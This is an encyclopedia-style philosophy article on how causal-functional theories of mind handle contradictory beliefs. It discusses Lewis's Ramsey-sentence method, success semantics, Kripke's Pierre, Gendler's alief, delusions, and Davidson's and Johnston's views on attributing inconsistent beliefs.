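# Contradictory beliefs in causal-functional theories of mind

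## What is a causal-functional theory of belief, and why do contradictory beliefs trouble it?

A causal-functional theory of mind identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Philosophers usually call the general view functionalism. On such a theory, pain is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and typically leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. What the state is made of makes no difference to whether it is pain. The pattern of causes and effects is the state's causal role, and the physical or computational state that occupies that role in a given creature or machine is the realizer. Functionalism took shape in the mid-twentieth century and is still one of the standard accounts of belief.

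Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude people have toward anything they take to be true. In this sense, the word does not imply faith or hesitation. Almost everyone believes that cows are larger than mice, even though the thought rarely occurs to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) classes belief as a propositional attitude, which is a relation between a person and a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and different sentences can express the same one, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Hope, doubt and desire also relate people to propositions, so something must distinguish belief from them.

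For a functionalist, a mental state is a belief because of its causal role. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into three sets of conditions. Input conditions specify what typically causes a belief, which in most cases is evidence for it. Seeing rain, for example, leads to the belief that it is raining. Internal conditions specify how the belief interacts with other mental states. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this as settled when she works out whether the match will go ahead. Output conditions specify the actions that follow. The usual formula is that a belief typically causes behaviour that would tend to satisfy the person's desires if the belief were true. Carrying an umbrella, for example, serves the desire to stay dry if it is raining.

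Contradictory beliefs first seem to be a problem for the output condition. A person who believes p tends to act in ways that succeed if p is true, and a person who believes not-p tends to act in ways that succeed if p is false. Yet people sometimes seem to believe both. If a state is the belief that p only because of what it does, and a second state in the same person does the opposite, it is unclear how either can do what the definition requires.

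### From behaviour to causal roles

Before functionalism, many philosophers hoped to define mental states by behaviour alone. Stephen Stich, in *The Theory-Theory* (1983), recalls Rudolf Carnap's proposal that John believes that snow is white if he is disposed to say yes to the sentence "Snow is white" or to an equivalent one. The proposal fails because John may want to mislead his questioner, or may expect a beating for an honest answer. One could specify that John would say yes if he understands English, is paying attention, wants to reveal his opinion and has no stronger conflicting desire. But each of these conditions uses a mental term, so the definition of one mental state now depends on others that have not been defined.

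The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. The belief that it will rain leads a person to fetch an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. Combined with other beliefs and desires, the same belief leads to quite different behaviour, so no belief has a behaviour unique to it.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

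The way out of the circle was a technique devised by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), which the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) applied to the mind. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces it with a detective story. A detective tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but by the end everybody understands them, because they stand for whichever three people did those things. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio, then X is Plum.

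Lewis's proposal is to treat everyday psychology as the detective's story, with "belief", "desire" and "pain" in the place of X, Y and Z. A theory of three sentences is enough to show how it works:

1. Rain on the window typically causes the belief that it is raining.
2. A soaking typically causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together typically cause a person to pick up an umbrella.

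These are platitudes, and Lewis wanted only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The next step is to divide the vocabulary into two groups. The theoretical terms, or T-terms, are those the theory introduces, here "the belief that it is raining" (b for short) and "the desire to stay dry" (d). The rest are O-terms ("O" for "old"), such as "rain", "umbrella" and "typically causes", which a listener already understands. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) makes the same distinction for scientific theories in general.

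Now write the three sentences as one long sentence, T[b, d], and replace the two mental terms with variables:

∃x ∃y T[x, y]

In English: there are two states, x and y, such that rain on the window typically causes x, a soaking typically causes y, and x and y together typically cause a person to pick up an umbrella. This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It contains no mental word at all, and yet it describes the same pattern of causes and effects as the original. The definition can then go as follows:

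b = the first member of the one pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T[x, y]

The second state is the desire to stay dry. Each state is defined partly by its relation to the other, but the definition is not circular, because it introduces both at once through a pattern that someone can understand without knowing any psychology.

Science must then find out what occupies these roles. Suppose physiologists discover two states of the human brain, N₁ and N₂, that stand in exactly these causal relations. Then the belief that it is raining is N₁. Lewis insists that this identification follows deductively from the definition and the discovery. In a different creature, something else may occupy the role. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis mentions patterns of charge on a silicon chip and even the jangling of a great many beer cans. He expects that states very unlike any in a human nervous system may one day occupy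 the roles in artificial intelligences.

The roles may also have no occupant, or two. The mental terms name nothing if no pair of states satisfies the theory or, as Lewis allows in passing, comes near enough to satisfying it. In the same way, "X" names nobody if the detective made up the story. In 1972 Lewis held that the terms also name nothing if two different pairs satisfy the theory equally well, but by the time of *Reduction of Mind* he leaned toward calling them ambiguous in that case.

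Stich doubts that the three sentences about rain can be extended into a theory of belief. Pain has typical stimuli and typical behaviour, but many beliefs lack one or the other. Nothing typically causes the belief that Mozart was a Freemason, and the belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta hardly affects what anyone does. Nobody has ever believed that pickles fill Buckingham Palace from floor to ceiling, so that belief has no effects at all. Inference is no easier to use, because every belief has infinitely many inferential links to others, and these links do not simply follow the laws of logic. People who think that all Italians love pasta will conclude that Sven loves pasta if they hear that he is Italian, but not if they hear a premise whose equivalence to "Sven is Italian" takes a logician a week to prove.

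A footnote in Lewis's 1972 paper contains a partial reply. He suggests that there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers. The platitudes then contain variables for propositions. For example, for any p and q, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, typically comes to believe q. One such sentence covers beliefs about Mozart, Ouagadougou and the pickles. It helps less with the other half of Stich's complaint, since it doesn't specify which inferences people expect of one another. Lewis later conceded that the principles of everyday psychology are tacit, like the grammar of one's native language, and that collecting platitudes will not reveal them.

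A causal-functional theory defines belief by a general principle that applies to any proposition p, so the same principle also applies to not-p. Someone who holds contradictory beliefs must therefore stand in the same relation to both propositions.

### Contradictory, inconsistent and incompatible beliefs

Beliefs can conflict in several ways, some of which are harder for the theory to accommodate than others. Contradictory beliefs are a belief that p and a belief that not-p, held by one agent at the same time. Someone who thought yesterday that the shop was open and thinks today that it is shut has only changed her mind. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true as a matter of logic, though no two of them need contradict each other. For example, a man might believe that either Ann or Bob has the key, that Ann does not have it, and that Bob does not have it. Any two of these beliefs can be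 true together, but not all three. Incompatible beliefs cannot all be true given some further fact, such as a fact of geometry.

The best-known example is of this last sort. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reports that he used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railway within 20 degrees of north-south meet at an angle of at least 50 degrees, so they cannot be roughly parallel. Each belief was reasonable enough on its own, and any two of them were consistent. When Lewis considered all three together, he concluded instead that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

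These beliefs lead to a contradiction in one short inference. If the street lies within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway lies within 20 degrees of the street, then the railway lies within 40 degrees of east-west, so it does not run roughly north-south. Someone who infers this from the first and third beliefs while keeping the second believes that the railway runs roughly north-south and also believes that it does not. People who hold incompatible or inconsistent beliefs are often a step or two from a plain contradiction that they have never had occasion to reach.

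It is a further question whether such a person believes the conjunction, "the railway runs north-south and it does not". Believing p and believing not-p is having two beliefs, each of which could be true. Believing "p and not-p" is having one belief that could not be true in any circumstances, and it is hard to think of anything that a person might do on the strength of it. To get from the pair to the conjunction one needs a principle, which logicians call agglomeration: whoever believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". Lewis rejects it for his own case. He allows that each of the three sentences about the street and the railway was true according to his beliefs, and denies that their conjunction was (his reason, in brief, is that the beliefs never all operated at once). This matters for how one states a ban on contradiction. Compare:

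(a) If someone believes p, she does not believe not-p.
(b) Nobody believes "p and not-p".

Given agglomeration, (b) implies (a). Without agglomeration, a theory can drop (a) and keep (b), which few people will want to give up.

Degrees of belief bring out another difference between contradictory and merely inconsistent beliefs. Many formal models of cognition replace plain belief with a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a person is. If the numbers obey the laws of probability, confidence in p and confidence in not-p add up to 1, so nobody can be more than half sure of both. If belief requires two-thirds confidence, then, a person cannot believe both p and not-p. But he can believe all three claims about the key, even though they are jointly inconsistent, because the laws of probability allow him to be two-thirds confident in each.

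### A definition that nothing fits

The first difficulty comes from (a). Some functionalists want the definition of belief to require rationality, and consistency is an obvious part of rationality. Brian Loar's *Mind and Meaning* (1981) is usually cited for a functional theory whose principles include consistency constraints. The simplest such constraint is (a), taken to hold for every person and proposition.

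There are good reasons to include a rationality requirement in a causal-functional theory of belief. One is an argument from Lewis's method, which Smithies, Lennon and Samuels set out in *Delusions and Madmen*, counting Loar among those who accept its conclusion. According to this argument, theoretical terms take their meaning from the causal roles that a theory assigns them. "Belief" is a term in everyday psychology, a theory that people know implicitly, and it refers to a state that responds sensibly to perception and reasoning and leads to sensible action. So anyone with beliefs is, by definition, at least minimally rational. Another reason is that the theory must distinguish belief from supposition and imagination. A student can easily suppose p for one argument and not-p for the next, and can imagine either at will. But believing one of them normally drives out belief in the other, and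 this is a large part of what makes it belief.

With (a) added to the theory, the Ramsey sentence asserts that there is a relation R between people and propositions that meets three conditions: evidence for p typically puts people in R to p, being in R to p typically leads to the appropriate actions, and nobody is ever in R to both p and not-p. Suppose a man has one state that does everything one expects of the belief that the railway runs north-south, and another that does everything one expects of the belief that it does not. A relation that connects him to both propositions violates the last condition. If that condition is strict, the relation is not belief, and since the theory uses a single relation for all his beliefs, he does not believe that grass is green either. In that case he has no desires either, because the theory defines its mental terms together.

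Lewis describes this kind of collapse for a different platitude. Suppose it were a strict part of everyday psychology that nobody ever believes she is in pain without being in pain. Then a person in whom the first state occurred without the second would have no mental states at all, since nothing in her would realize the theory. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects this supposition, and he does not apply the reasoning to consistency. But if consistency were a strict part of the theory, the same reasoning would imply that anyone with contradictory beliefs has no mental states. This is much harder to accept, since nobody would conclude that a man has no mind because he is muddled about a railway in Princeton.

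Removing one of the contradictory beliefs from the relation does not rescue the definition. Let R₁ be R without the belief that the railway does not run north-south, and let R₂ be R without the other belief. Both satisfy (a), and nothing favours one over the other. Under Lewis's 1972 rule, a term with two equally good candidates names nothing. Under his later rule, "belief" is ambiguous for this man, so he believes one thing in one sense of the word and the other in another sense. Neither rule gives the description that seemed right at first, that he simply believes both.

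A more promising idea is that the roles are defined by what is typical in a population. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis defines a mental state as the one that *typically* occupies a certain role in creatures of a certain kind. His definition covers even a madman whose states have abnormal causes and effects, because those states have the usual ones in other people. If the constraint itself were about what typically happens, this approach could also handle a lone person with contradictory beliefs among consistent believers. It helps less if mild contradictions are widespread, as they probably are. Lewis offers himself as an ordinary example of a person with mildly inconsistent beliefs.

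Smithies and colleagues would drop the demand for rationality. They argue that one can conceive of whole communities of madmen whose beliefs are not even minimally rational, and that the concept of belief sets no limit to how irrational a believer can be. This removes the difficulty, but it also gives up the theory that gave rise to it. On their view, the concept of belief is not a concept of a causal role, since people also know their beliefs from within, as feelings of conviction. A functionalist who wants to keep the theory has to loosen (a) or find a way for the believer to satisfy it.

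### Opposite actions

Dropping the constraint does not help with the next difficulty, which arises from the roles themselves. Suppose someone who wants to walk north comes to a railway. If she believes that it runs north-south, she will follow it. If she believes that it does not, she will look for another route. She cannot do both, so if she holds both beliefs, one of the two states will fail to produce the behaviour that was supposed to make it the belief it is.

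The same trouble arises with dispositions other than walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that philosophers commonly associate with believing p: to assent when someone asserts p, to be surprised if p turns out false, to accept q on learning that p implies q, and to rely on p when carrying out plans. A person who believed both p and not-p would have to assent to "the railway runs north-south" and to its denial. She would also have to be surprised by an accurate map, whatever it showed. Most people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs instead act on one or the other, and are surprised, if at all, only when they discover that they held both.

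A functionalist can reply that a disposition need not show itself on every occasion. The definitions describe what *typically* happens, and functionalists have long accepted beliefs that produce no behaviour, such as those of a paralysed man with a full mental life, or of a citizen of Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong and keeps quiet. This reply is fair, but as it stands it does not cover contradictory beliefs. In those cases, the behaviour returns once the paralysis or the secret police are removed. With contradictory beliefs, the obstacle to each is the other, and because both concern exactly the same matters, any occasion for acting on p is also an occasion for acting on not-p. Unless something keeps them from being active together, one will always interfere with the other, and it becomes hard to say what "typically" refers to.

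How serious this is depends on what one takes a belief to be. On a dispositional account, to believe p is to be disposed, overall, to act as though p were the case. Nobody can be disposed overall to act both as though the railway runs north-south and as though it does not, so on this account the idea of a contradictory believer is nearly incoherent. On a representational account, beliefs are stored items with a content, and two contradictory items can be in memory whether or not both affect behaviour. The question is then whether both count as beliefs. How the mind stores beliefs also matters. Sentences in a mental language can contradict each other as easily as sentences on paper, but a single map cannot show one railway running in two directions. The Stanford entry remarks that it is unclear how a map-like system could hold inconsistent beliefs unless the mind has several maps.

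### No conditions of success

The remaining difficulty concerns content, or what makes a state the belief that *p* rather than some other belief. Many functionalists want the causal role to settle this as well, and the output condition suggests how. If beliefs cause actions that would satisfy the agent's desires were the beliefs true, a functionalist can define the content of the beliefs as the condition under which those actions would succeed. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) gives belief a role of this kind, and J. T. Whyte's "success semantics" (1990), which goes back to an idea of Ramsey's, makes it a theory of truth conditions. For example, someone who reaches for an umbrella to stay dry has a belief whose content is, roughly, whatever has to be true for the umbrella to help.

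Because no belief leads to action alone, the formula applies most directly to all of an agent's beliefs taken together. It is convenient to use possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be and the content of a belief is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. Let W be the set of all possible worlds and [p] the set of worlds in which p is true. Let S be the set of worlds in which the actions that come from the agent's beliefs and desires would satisfy those desires. For an agent who believes p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and acts on all of these beliefs, the formula gives

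S = [p₁] ∩ [p₂] ∩ … ∩ [pₙ]

In words, her actions succeed in just those worlds where everything she believes is true. (This is an idealization, since people sometimes succeed by luck, but it is what the theory requires if success is to fix content.) Now suppose that p and not-p are both on the list. The worlds in which not-p is true are all the worlds outside [p], and therefore

S ⊆ [p] ∩ (W − [p]) = ∅

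There is no world in which her actions succeed, so the theory has no condition to identify as the content of what she believes.

S is also the same empty set for everyone with contradictory beliefs, so the model assigns the same total state of belief to a woman with contradictory beliefs about a railway and a man with contradictory beliefs about the age of the universe. On the usual reading of such a model, an agent believes q if q is true in every world in S. When S has no members, this condition holds for any q, so the woman believes that the railway runs north-south, that it is a canal and that there are no railways. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* describes the "Unified Picture" behind this model, on which one set of worlds represents everything an agent believes, as playing a significant role in epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory.

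The derivation requires only that the sets of worlds have no member in common, not that two of the beliefs be direct opposites. The three beliefs about the key meet that condition, and so do Lewis's three beliefs about the street and the railway, provided that every world in W respects ordinary geometry. This difficulty therefore affects more cases than the one about definition. None of Lewis's original three beliefs is the denial of another, so they do not violate (a), and a theory that includes (a) can count him as a believer. But success semantics, applied to all his beliefs at once, leaves them without content even before he draws the inference that would make them contradictory.

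If one assigned success conditions to each belief separately, by asking when the actions that come from that belief alone would succeed, the belief that p would get [p] and the belief that not-p would get W − [p], neither of which is empty. The simple version of this approach fails because, as Chisholm's point about the umbrella shows, actions come from many beliefs working together. To isolate the contribution of p, one has to suppose that the other beliefs behind the action are true. For a contradictory believer, these include not-p, so one would need a principled way to leave it out.

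Lewis presumably found his way around Princeton well enough before he noticed that his beliefs contradicted each other. Some of his walks along Nassau Street got him where he wanted to go, and we can easily say what he took for granted on each of them. An account on which his actions had no success conditions is therefore wrong about him, and its most likely mistake is the assumption that he acted on all of his beliefs every time.

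Philosophers have responded to these difficulties in four main ways. Some deny that the beliefs really conflict, arguing that the agent does not fully believe both or that the beliefs differ in content more than the words suggest. Others, including Lewis and Stalnaker, divide the agent's beliefs into consistent fragments, each of which guides some of the agent's actions and inferences. A third group holds that a single undivided system can have both beliefs, and that a theory of belief should allow for this. The fourth response redefines causal roles so that a belief need only make its typical effects more likely. Two contradictory beliefs can each do this even if at most one of them produces those effects on any given occasion.

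## Can apparent contradictions in belief be explained away?

The simplest way to protect a causal-functional theory from contradictory beliefs is to deny that anybody holds them. Perhaps the person has dropped one of the beliefs, or means something different from what her words suggest, or has one belief and some other kind of state. If so, the theory does not have to explain how the belief that p and the belief that not-p can both play their causal roles in one person. Such denials are often correct, but each is a claim about the person that could turn out to be false.

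### Changed minds, lies and misused words

People can make contradictory assertions without having contradictory beliefs. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022) gives two everyday examples. Someone who asserts that lichen is a type of moss, and later asserts that it is not, has probably learned something in the meantime and changed her mind. Someone else might lie to a friend who has an irrational fear of fungus, saying that lichen is a moss so that the friend will come hiking, and tell everyone else the truth.

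Ambiguous wording can also make beliefs seem contradictory. The American philosopher W. V. Quine observed that when an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that he understands the question in two senses, not that he affirms and denies the same thing. *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?* (Tarnowski, 2020) traces a tradition of interpretation back to this remark.

These explanations are fairly easy to test. If a woman has changed her mind about lichen, her old belief should no longer affect what she does, so it counts against the explanation if she goes on filing her specimens under mosses. A liar should have a motive, and should rely on only one of the two claims when she has nothing to gain by pretending. Someone who misuses a word should use it oddly in other sentences too. This last test matters for Cotard's delusion, in which patients may claim to be dead.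 When doctors asked one patient, known as LU, whether she had ever seen a dead person, she said that she had seen her grandmother's body, and had known that her grandmother was dead because her eyes were closed and she was not moving. LU evidently meant by "dead" what other people mean by it. (Studies in which people endorse contradictory conspiracy theories need similar checks, since agreeing with a sentence on a questionnaire is not yet believing it.)

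### Pierre and the two names for London

Sometimes a speaker is sincere, uses every word correctly and still seems to contradict himself. The philosopher Saul Kripke described the best-known case in 1979. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a famous city called "Londres", and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating from French, and accepts "London is not pretty". He still accepts the French sentence because he thinks Londres is a different city.

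If people believe what they sincerely assert, and translation preserves what they assert, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. Yet he may be a leading logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. Logic alone cannot show him his mistake, because he lacks a piece of information about geography.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, uses the case to refute a natural way of modelling beliefs as sets of possible worlds. It makes three assumptions:

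1. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" ascribes to Pierre a belief whose object is the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses.
2. This proposition is true in exactly those worlds where London is pretty.
3. Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no world in which their objects are all true.

Let L be the set of worlds in which London is pretty, and W, as before, the set of all worlds. The objects of Pierre's two beliefs are then L and W − L, which have no world in common, so the model implies that he is inconsistent. Since Pierre has made no logical error, at least one assumption must be false.

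Lewis rejects the first. He imagines a world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French called it "Londres", and everything they said about its beauty was true. London meanwhile decayed into slums, and nobody mentioned it to Pierre until he had to live there. To Pierre, everything in this world seems just as it does in ours. He would not be surprised to learn that it was the real world, except perhaps to find that he had been right about everything. All his beliefs are true there, although London is ugly. The belief that he expresses with "Londres est jolie" therefore cannot have L as its object.

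The model works better if it sorts worlds by how Pierre identifies each city. Let A be the set of worlds in which the city he heard about in France as "Londres" is pretty, and B the set in which the city he now lives in is not. The Bristol world belongs to both, so

A ∩ B ≠ ∅

This also restores the success conditions of Pierre's actions. If he saves up for a holiday in Londres while avoiding walks around London, there are worlds in which both plans turn out well. But the model now needs a further rule to explain why we can use the single name "London" to report truly his beliefs involving A or B. A plausible rule would mention that London is the city to which both the French gossip and the English slum connect Pierre. Lewis thinks something of this sort may belong in a satisfactory analysis, but says he has no solution to offer.

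Some philosophers accept that Pierre contradicts himself, which *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* describes as one popular response to the puzzle. Lewis's reply to a related objection suggests that this response would do little harm to a causal-functional theory. If the content of a belief depends partly on the world outside the believer's head, then Pierre's beliefs may contradict each other, but there is no longer reason to expect a good logician to notice. There is also little reason to expect the two beliefs to interfere with each other, since he thinks they are about different cities.

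Lewis's account also gives a test for other cases. If the contents differ, some possible world should fit everything the person believes, and it should not surprise her to hear that she lives in it. Pierre passes this test, but Lewis would have failed it when he was muddled about Princeton, because no possible world contains a street and a railway laid out as he believed. If Pierre learned and fully accepted that Londres is London, but still relied on the city's being pretty in some of his plans and ugly in others, different contents would no longer explain his behaviour.

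### Alief

Another way to deny the contradiction is to deny that one of the two states is a belief. In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one visitor clinging to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. She presumably believed that the walkway was safe, or she would not have stepped onto it. Gendler (2007) argues in *Alief and Belief* that she did not also believe that it was dangerous. She had what Gendler calls an alief, a state that links a representation, a feeling and a pattern of behaviour by association. Something in the person or her surroundings activates the alief, as the sight of the drop did here, causing fear and an urge to retreat. A belief leads to action only together with a desire, while an alief triggers a response directly. Because the two states differ in causal role, this explanation is a natural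 one for a functionalist to adopt.

Gendler reaches it by elimination. The visitor is not trying to deceive anyone, and she is not deceiving herself, since she readily affirms the glass will hold. She is not gambling either, and if asked to bet, she would bet on the glass. She also has not forgotten that it is safe. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues found something similar in a study of disgust. They gave people a piece of fudge, then offered two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. People knew the ingredients were the same but were still reluctant to eat the piece shaped like faeces.

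A case from Gendler's own life is more disputable. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven, borrowed cash from a friend in Baltimore, and began searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. Gendler insists that she was consciously thinking at that moment that the wallet was in New Haven, and ascribes the search to an alief. Johnston thinks a lapse of memory briefly gave her inconsistent beliefs. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes alief as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus, and the search looks like habit. But it is hard to be sure what she was thinking from her memory alone.

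Other philosophers doubt that alief explains so much. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases, and Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler supposes. Gendler's definition suggests a test. An alief should produce much the same response whatever the person wants, while a belief should produce different actions when it combines with different desires. If the visitor to the canyon also warned strangers about the glass to keep them safe, her fear would be functioning as a belief. A harder case is the person who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as though they were not. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, places her in a state between believing and not believing. If she wants to hire the cleverest applicant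 and this leads her to pass over black candidates, her prejudice is combining with her desires as a belief would, so calling it an alief is not enough.

### Delusions and the causal role of belief

Delusions raise the same question about states that people do affirm. A patient with schizophrenia may say that the nurses are trying to poison him and then eat the food that they bring. Writers on schizophrenia call this double bookkeeping. He seems to believe both that the nurses are dangerous and that they are not. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that the delusion is a belief. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The causal role argument against doxasticism about delusions*, set out their main argument as follows ("doxasticism" is the view that delusions are beliefs):

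1. Many delusions do not play the causal role of belief.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays that role.
3. Therefore, many delusions are not beliefs.

The clinical evidence for premise 1 is that delusions resist counterevidence, clash with the patient's other beliefs and often have little effect on action or emotion. One man with Capgras delusion, the conviction that a double has replaced someone close to the patient, was consistently gentle with his wife's supposed double. Philosophers who accept the argument have classified delusions as imaginings, as perceptual inferences or as something between belief and imagination.

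Miyazono and Bortolotti reply that the evidence is mixed. Other people with Capgras delusion have attacked and even killed the supposed impostors. A man who thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist, attacked it with an axe and then a gun, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds. When patients do not act on their delusions, it may be because they have lost motivation, which is common in schizophrenia and can have many causes, including depression and low confidence in one's abilities. And if a state could not count as a belief when the person resisted evidence and contradicted themselves, many ordinary people would have far fewer beliefs than we suppose.

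The appeal to motivation explains inaction better than it explains contrary action. It may well explain why a patient doesn't call the police about the nurses. But eating a meal also takes some motivation, and it is odd to eat food one believes is poisoned. Miyazono and Bortolotti mention that conflicting attitudes to the delusion may give a patient incompatible goals. This explains contrary action better, but it brings back the conflict that the argument was supposed to remove.

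Functionalists usually take premise 2 for granted, since it follows from their definition of belief, but Miyazono and Bortolotti find no good independent argument for it. We normally tell what people believe from their behaviour, just as we tell a room's temperature from a thermometer, but a broken thermometer does not change the temperature. They also point to a rival theory, teleo-functionalism, which defines a mental state by what evolution selected it to do. A kidney that fails to filter blood is still a kidney, and on this theory a belief that fails to guide action can still be a belief. Because evolution selected the mechanisms that produce and use beliefs rather than the individual beliefs, a delusion counts as a belief on this theory only if it comes from belief-producing mechanisms and feeds into belief-using ones.

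This makes the dispute partly empirical. Miyazono and Bortolotti think it very likely that the same mechanisms produce delusions and ordinary beliefs. People with Capgras delusion, for example, lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces, and the delusion seems to arise from this strange experience much as other beliefs arise from normal experience. They offer less on whether the same mechanisms also use delusions, and they add that resisting the argument does not prove that delusions are beliefs. It would be hardest to deny that a particular patient holds contradictory beliefs if the delusion and the sober belief each guided choices that involved real sacrifice, and each did so in combination with several different desires.

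### Are contradictory beliefs possible?

A more ambitious view rules out contradictory beliefs in every case. Aristotle held that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz (1878–1956) called this the psychological principle of non-contradiction, to distinguish it from the principles that no statement is both true and false and that nothing both has and lacks the same property.

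Aristotle tried to show that no one can hold contradictory beliefs by arguing that a thing cannot have contrary properties at once, and that contradictory opinions are contrary properties of a mind. Łukasiewicz objected that this confuses logic with psychology. Contradiction is a relation between propositions, and two states of mind do not exclude each other just because the propositions they concern do. Similarly, a shopkeeper can own both a sign that reads "open" and one that reads "closed".

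Tarnowski distinguishes a descriptive and a normative reading of the principle and rejects both. On the descriptive reading, no one can have contradictory beliefs. On the normative reading, the principle is a rule for using the word "belief" that forbids ascribing contradictory beliefs to anybody.

Ruth Barcan Marcus's argument for the descriptive reading relies on the dispositional account of belief and on the claim that nobody can act as if it were both raining and not raining. Tarnowski answers that each belief has its own pattern of behaviour, and that someone might show signs of both. This is true, but he also needs to explain how a person can have both dispositions at once, since showing signs of each on different days may only mean that she keeps changing her mind.

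The logician Wilfrid Hodges makes a weaker claim, that one cannot fully believe two things one knows to be inconsistent. Tarnowski suggests that this rests on the psychological assumption that people drop any belief they learn is false. But learning that p is false means coming to believe not-p, so the assumption already excludes contradictory beliefs. He concludes that the descriptive principle can at best be an empirical generalization, and that the evidence is against it.

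Some of this evidence is weaker than he suggests. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 93 people ranked possible outcomes for the tennis player Björn Borg if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. On average, they ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". This is a mistake about probabilities, but it does not show that anyone believed a proposition and its negation. A patient of the neurologists Nishio and Mori is a better example. He insisted that he was dead, and when his doctor asked whether a dead man could speak, he understood that his words defied logic but could not change his mind. Strictly speaking, even he held three jointly inconsistent beliefs (that he was dead, that he was speaking and that the dead do not speak) rather than a belief and its negation.

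Defenders of the normative reading can answer such cases by describing them differently. Daniel Dennett compares a theory of belief that tolerates a few contradictions to a rule of chess that permits a few illegal moves. He attributes people's mistakes to malfunctions, such as lapses of memory, rather than to contradictory beliefs. Tarnowski replies by citing Peter Wason's work on a card puzzle in which most people misapply a simple "if–then" rule. Wason pointed out the contradictions in their answers and finally let them turn over the cards, but 12 per cent never changed their minds. Such a persistent error is hard to explain as a passing malfunction.

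### Davidson's limits on attribution, and Johnston's reply

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential argument for the normative reading. As quoted by Johnston, he holds that a belief is the belief it is because of its relations to action and to other beliefs, so anyone who attributes beliefs to a person must treat her as largely rational. Davidson allows that people can have contradictory beliefs, but not that they can consider both at once. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has every reason to expect to fail again. Because that thought is painful, Carlos also believes that he will not fail. Davidson explains this by saying that Carlos's mind is divided.

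Johnston reconstructs the argument in seven steps. She calls a person's beliefs transparently inconsistent if the person is aware of all of them and aware that they are inconsistent.

1. We need to be able to interpret other people's beliefs.
2. We cannot interpret someone at all unless we assume that she is within the bounds of rationality.
3. So we cannot interpret her as having beliefs whose relations to one another lie too far outside those bounds.
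4. Transparently inconsistent beliefs lie too far outside them.
5. So we cannot interpret her as having transparently inconsistent beliefs.
6. A person has a set of beliefs only if we can interpret her as having it.
7. So nobody has transparently inconsistent beliefs.

Johnston accepts Davidson's general approach but rejects step 4. Davidson's reasons show that a believer must be *mostly* consistent, which allows exceptions, and consistency is only one part of being rational. Suppose a smoker resolves to quit for the fourth time. His record is evidence that he will smoke again, while his resolve and his power to act on it are evidence that he will not. If he believes both, each belief supports further inferences and plans. The first might lead him to avoid bars, and the second to turn down a smoking room for next month's holiday. An interpreter who refuses to attribute both beliefs must drop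 one, along with everything that depends on it. But Davidson holds that these connections make beliefs what they are, so his ban on contradiction can make a person less intelligible by his own standard.

She also explains why the ban seems so natural. People tidy up their reasons when they justify a conclusion to others, and a contradiction undermines the justification. Their explanations of how they actually came to think or do something are messier and may include conflicting beliefs. A causal-functional theory is about what causes what, so belief attributions in these explanations should matter more to it than those in justifications.

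Johnston thinks that people notice contradictions in their own beliefs and then wonder what to do about them. This could not happen if surveying both beliefs were enough to destroy one of them. A follower of Davidson could answer that people suspend both beliefs while they wonder, so the decisive evidence would be someone who sees the conflict clearly and continues to rely on both.

She admits a difficulty with her position. If the smoker is aware of both beliefs, it seems that he could join them and believe "I will smoke again and I will not". She prefers to deny that he draws this inference, and so gives up agglomeration, as Lewis did for his beliefs about Princeton. One could also deny that the smoker has contradictory beliefs, and say that he *intends* not to smoke and *believes* that he will.

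### Consistency by definition

Whenever a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, a theorist can call one of them a lie, an alief, an imagining or an intention, so it can seem that no evidence could count against the view that people's beliefs are consistent. If the theorist's only reason for doing this is that the two states conflict, then the claim that nobody has contradictory beliefs only describes how the theorist uses the word "belief".

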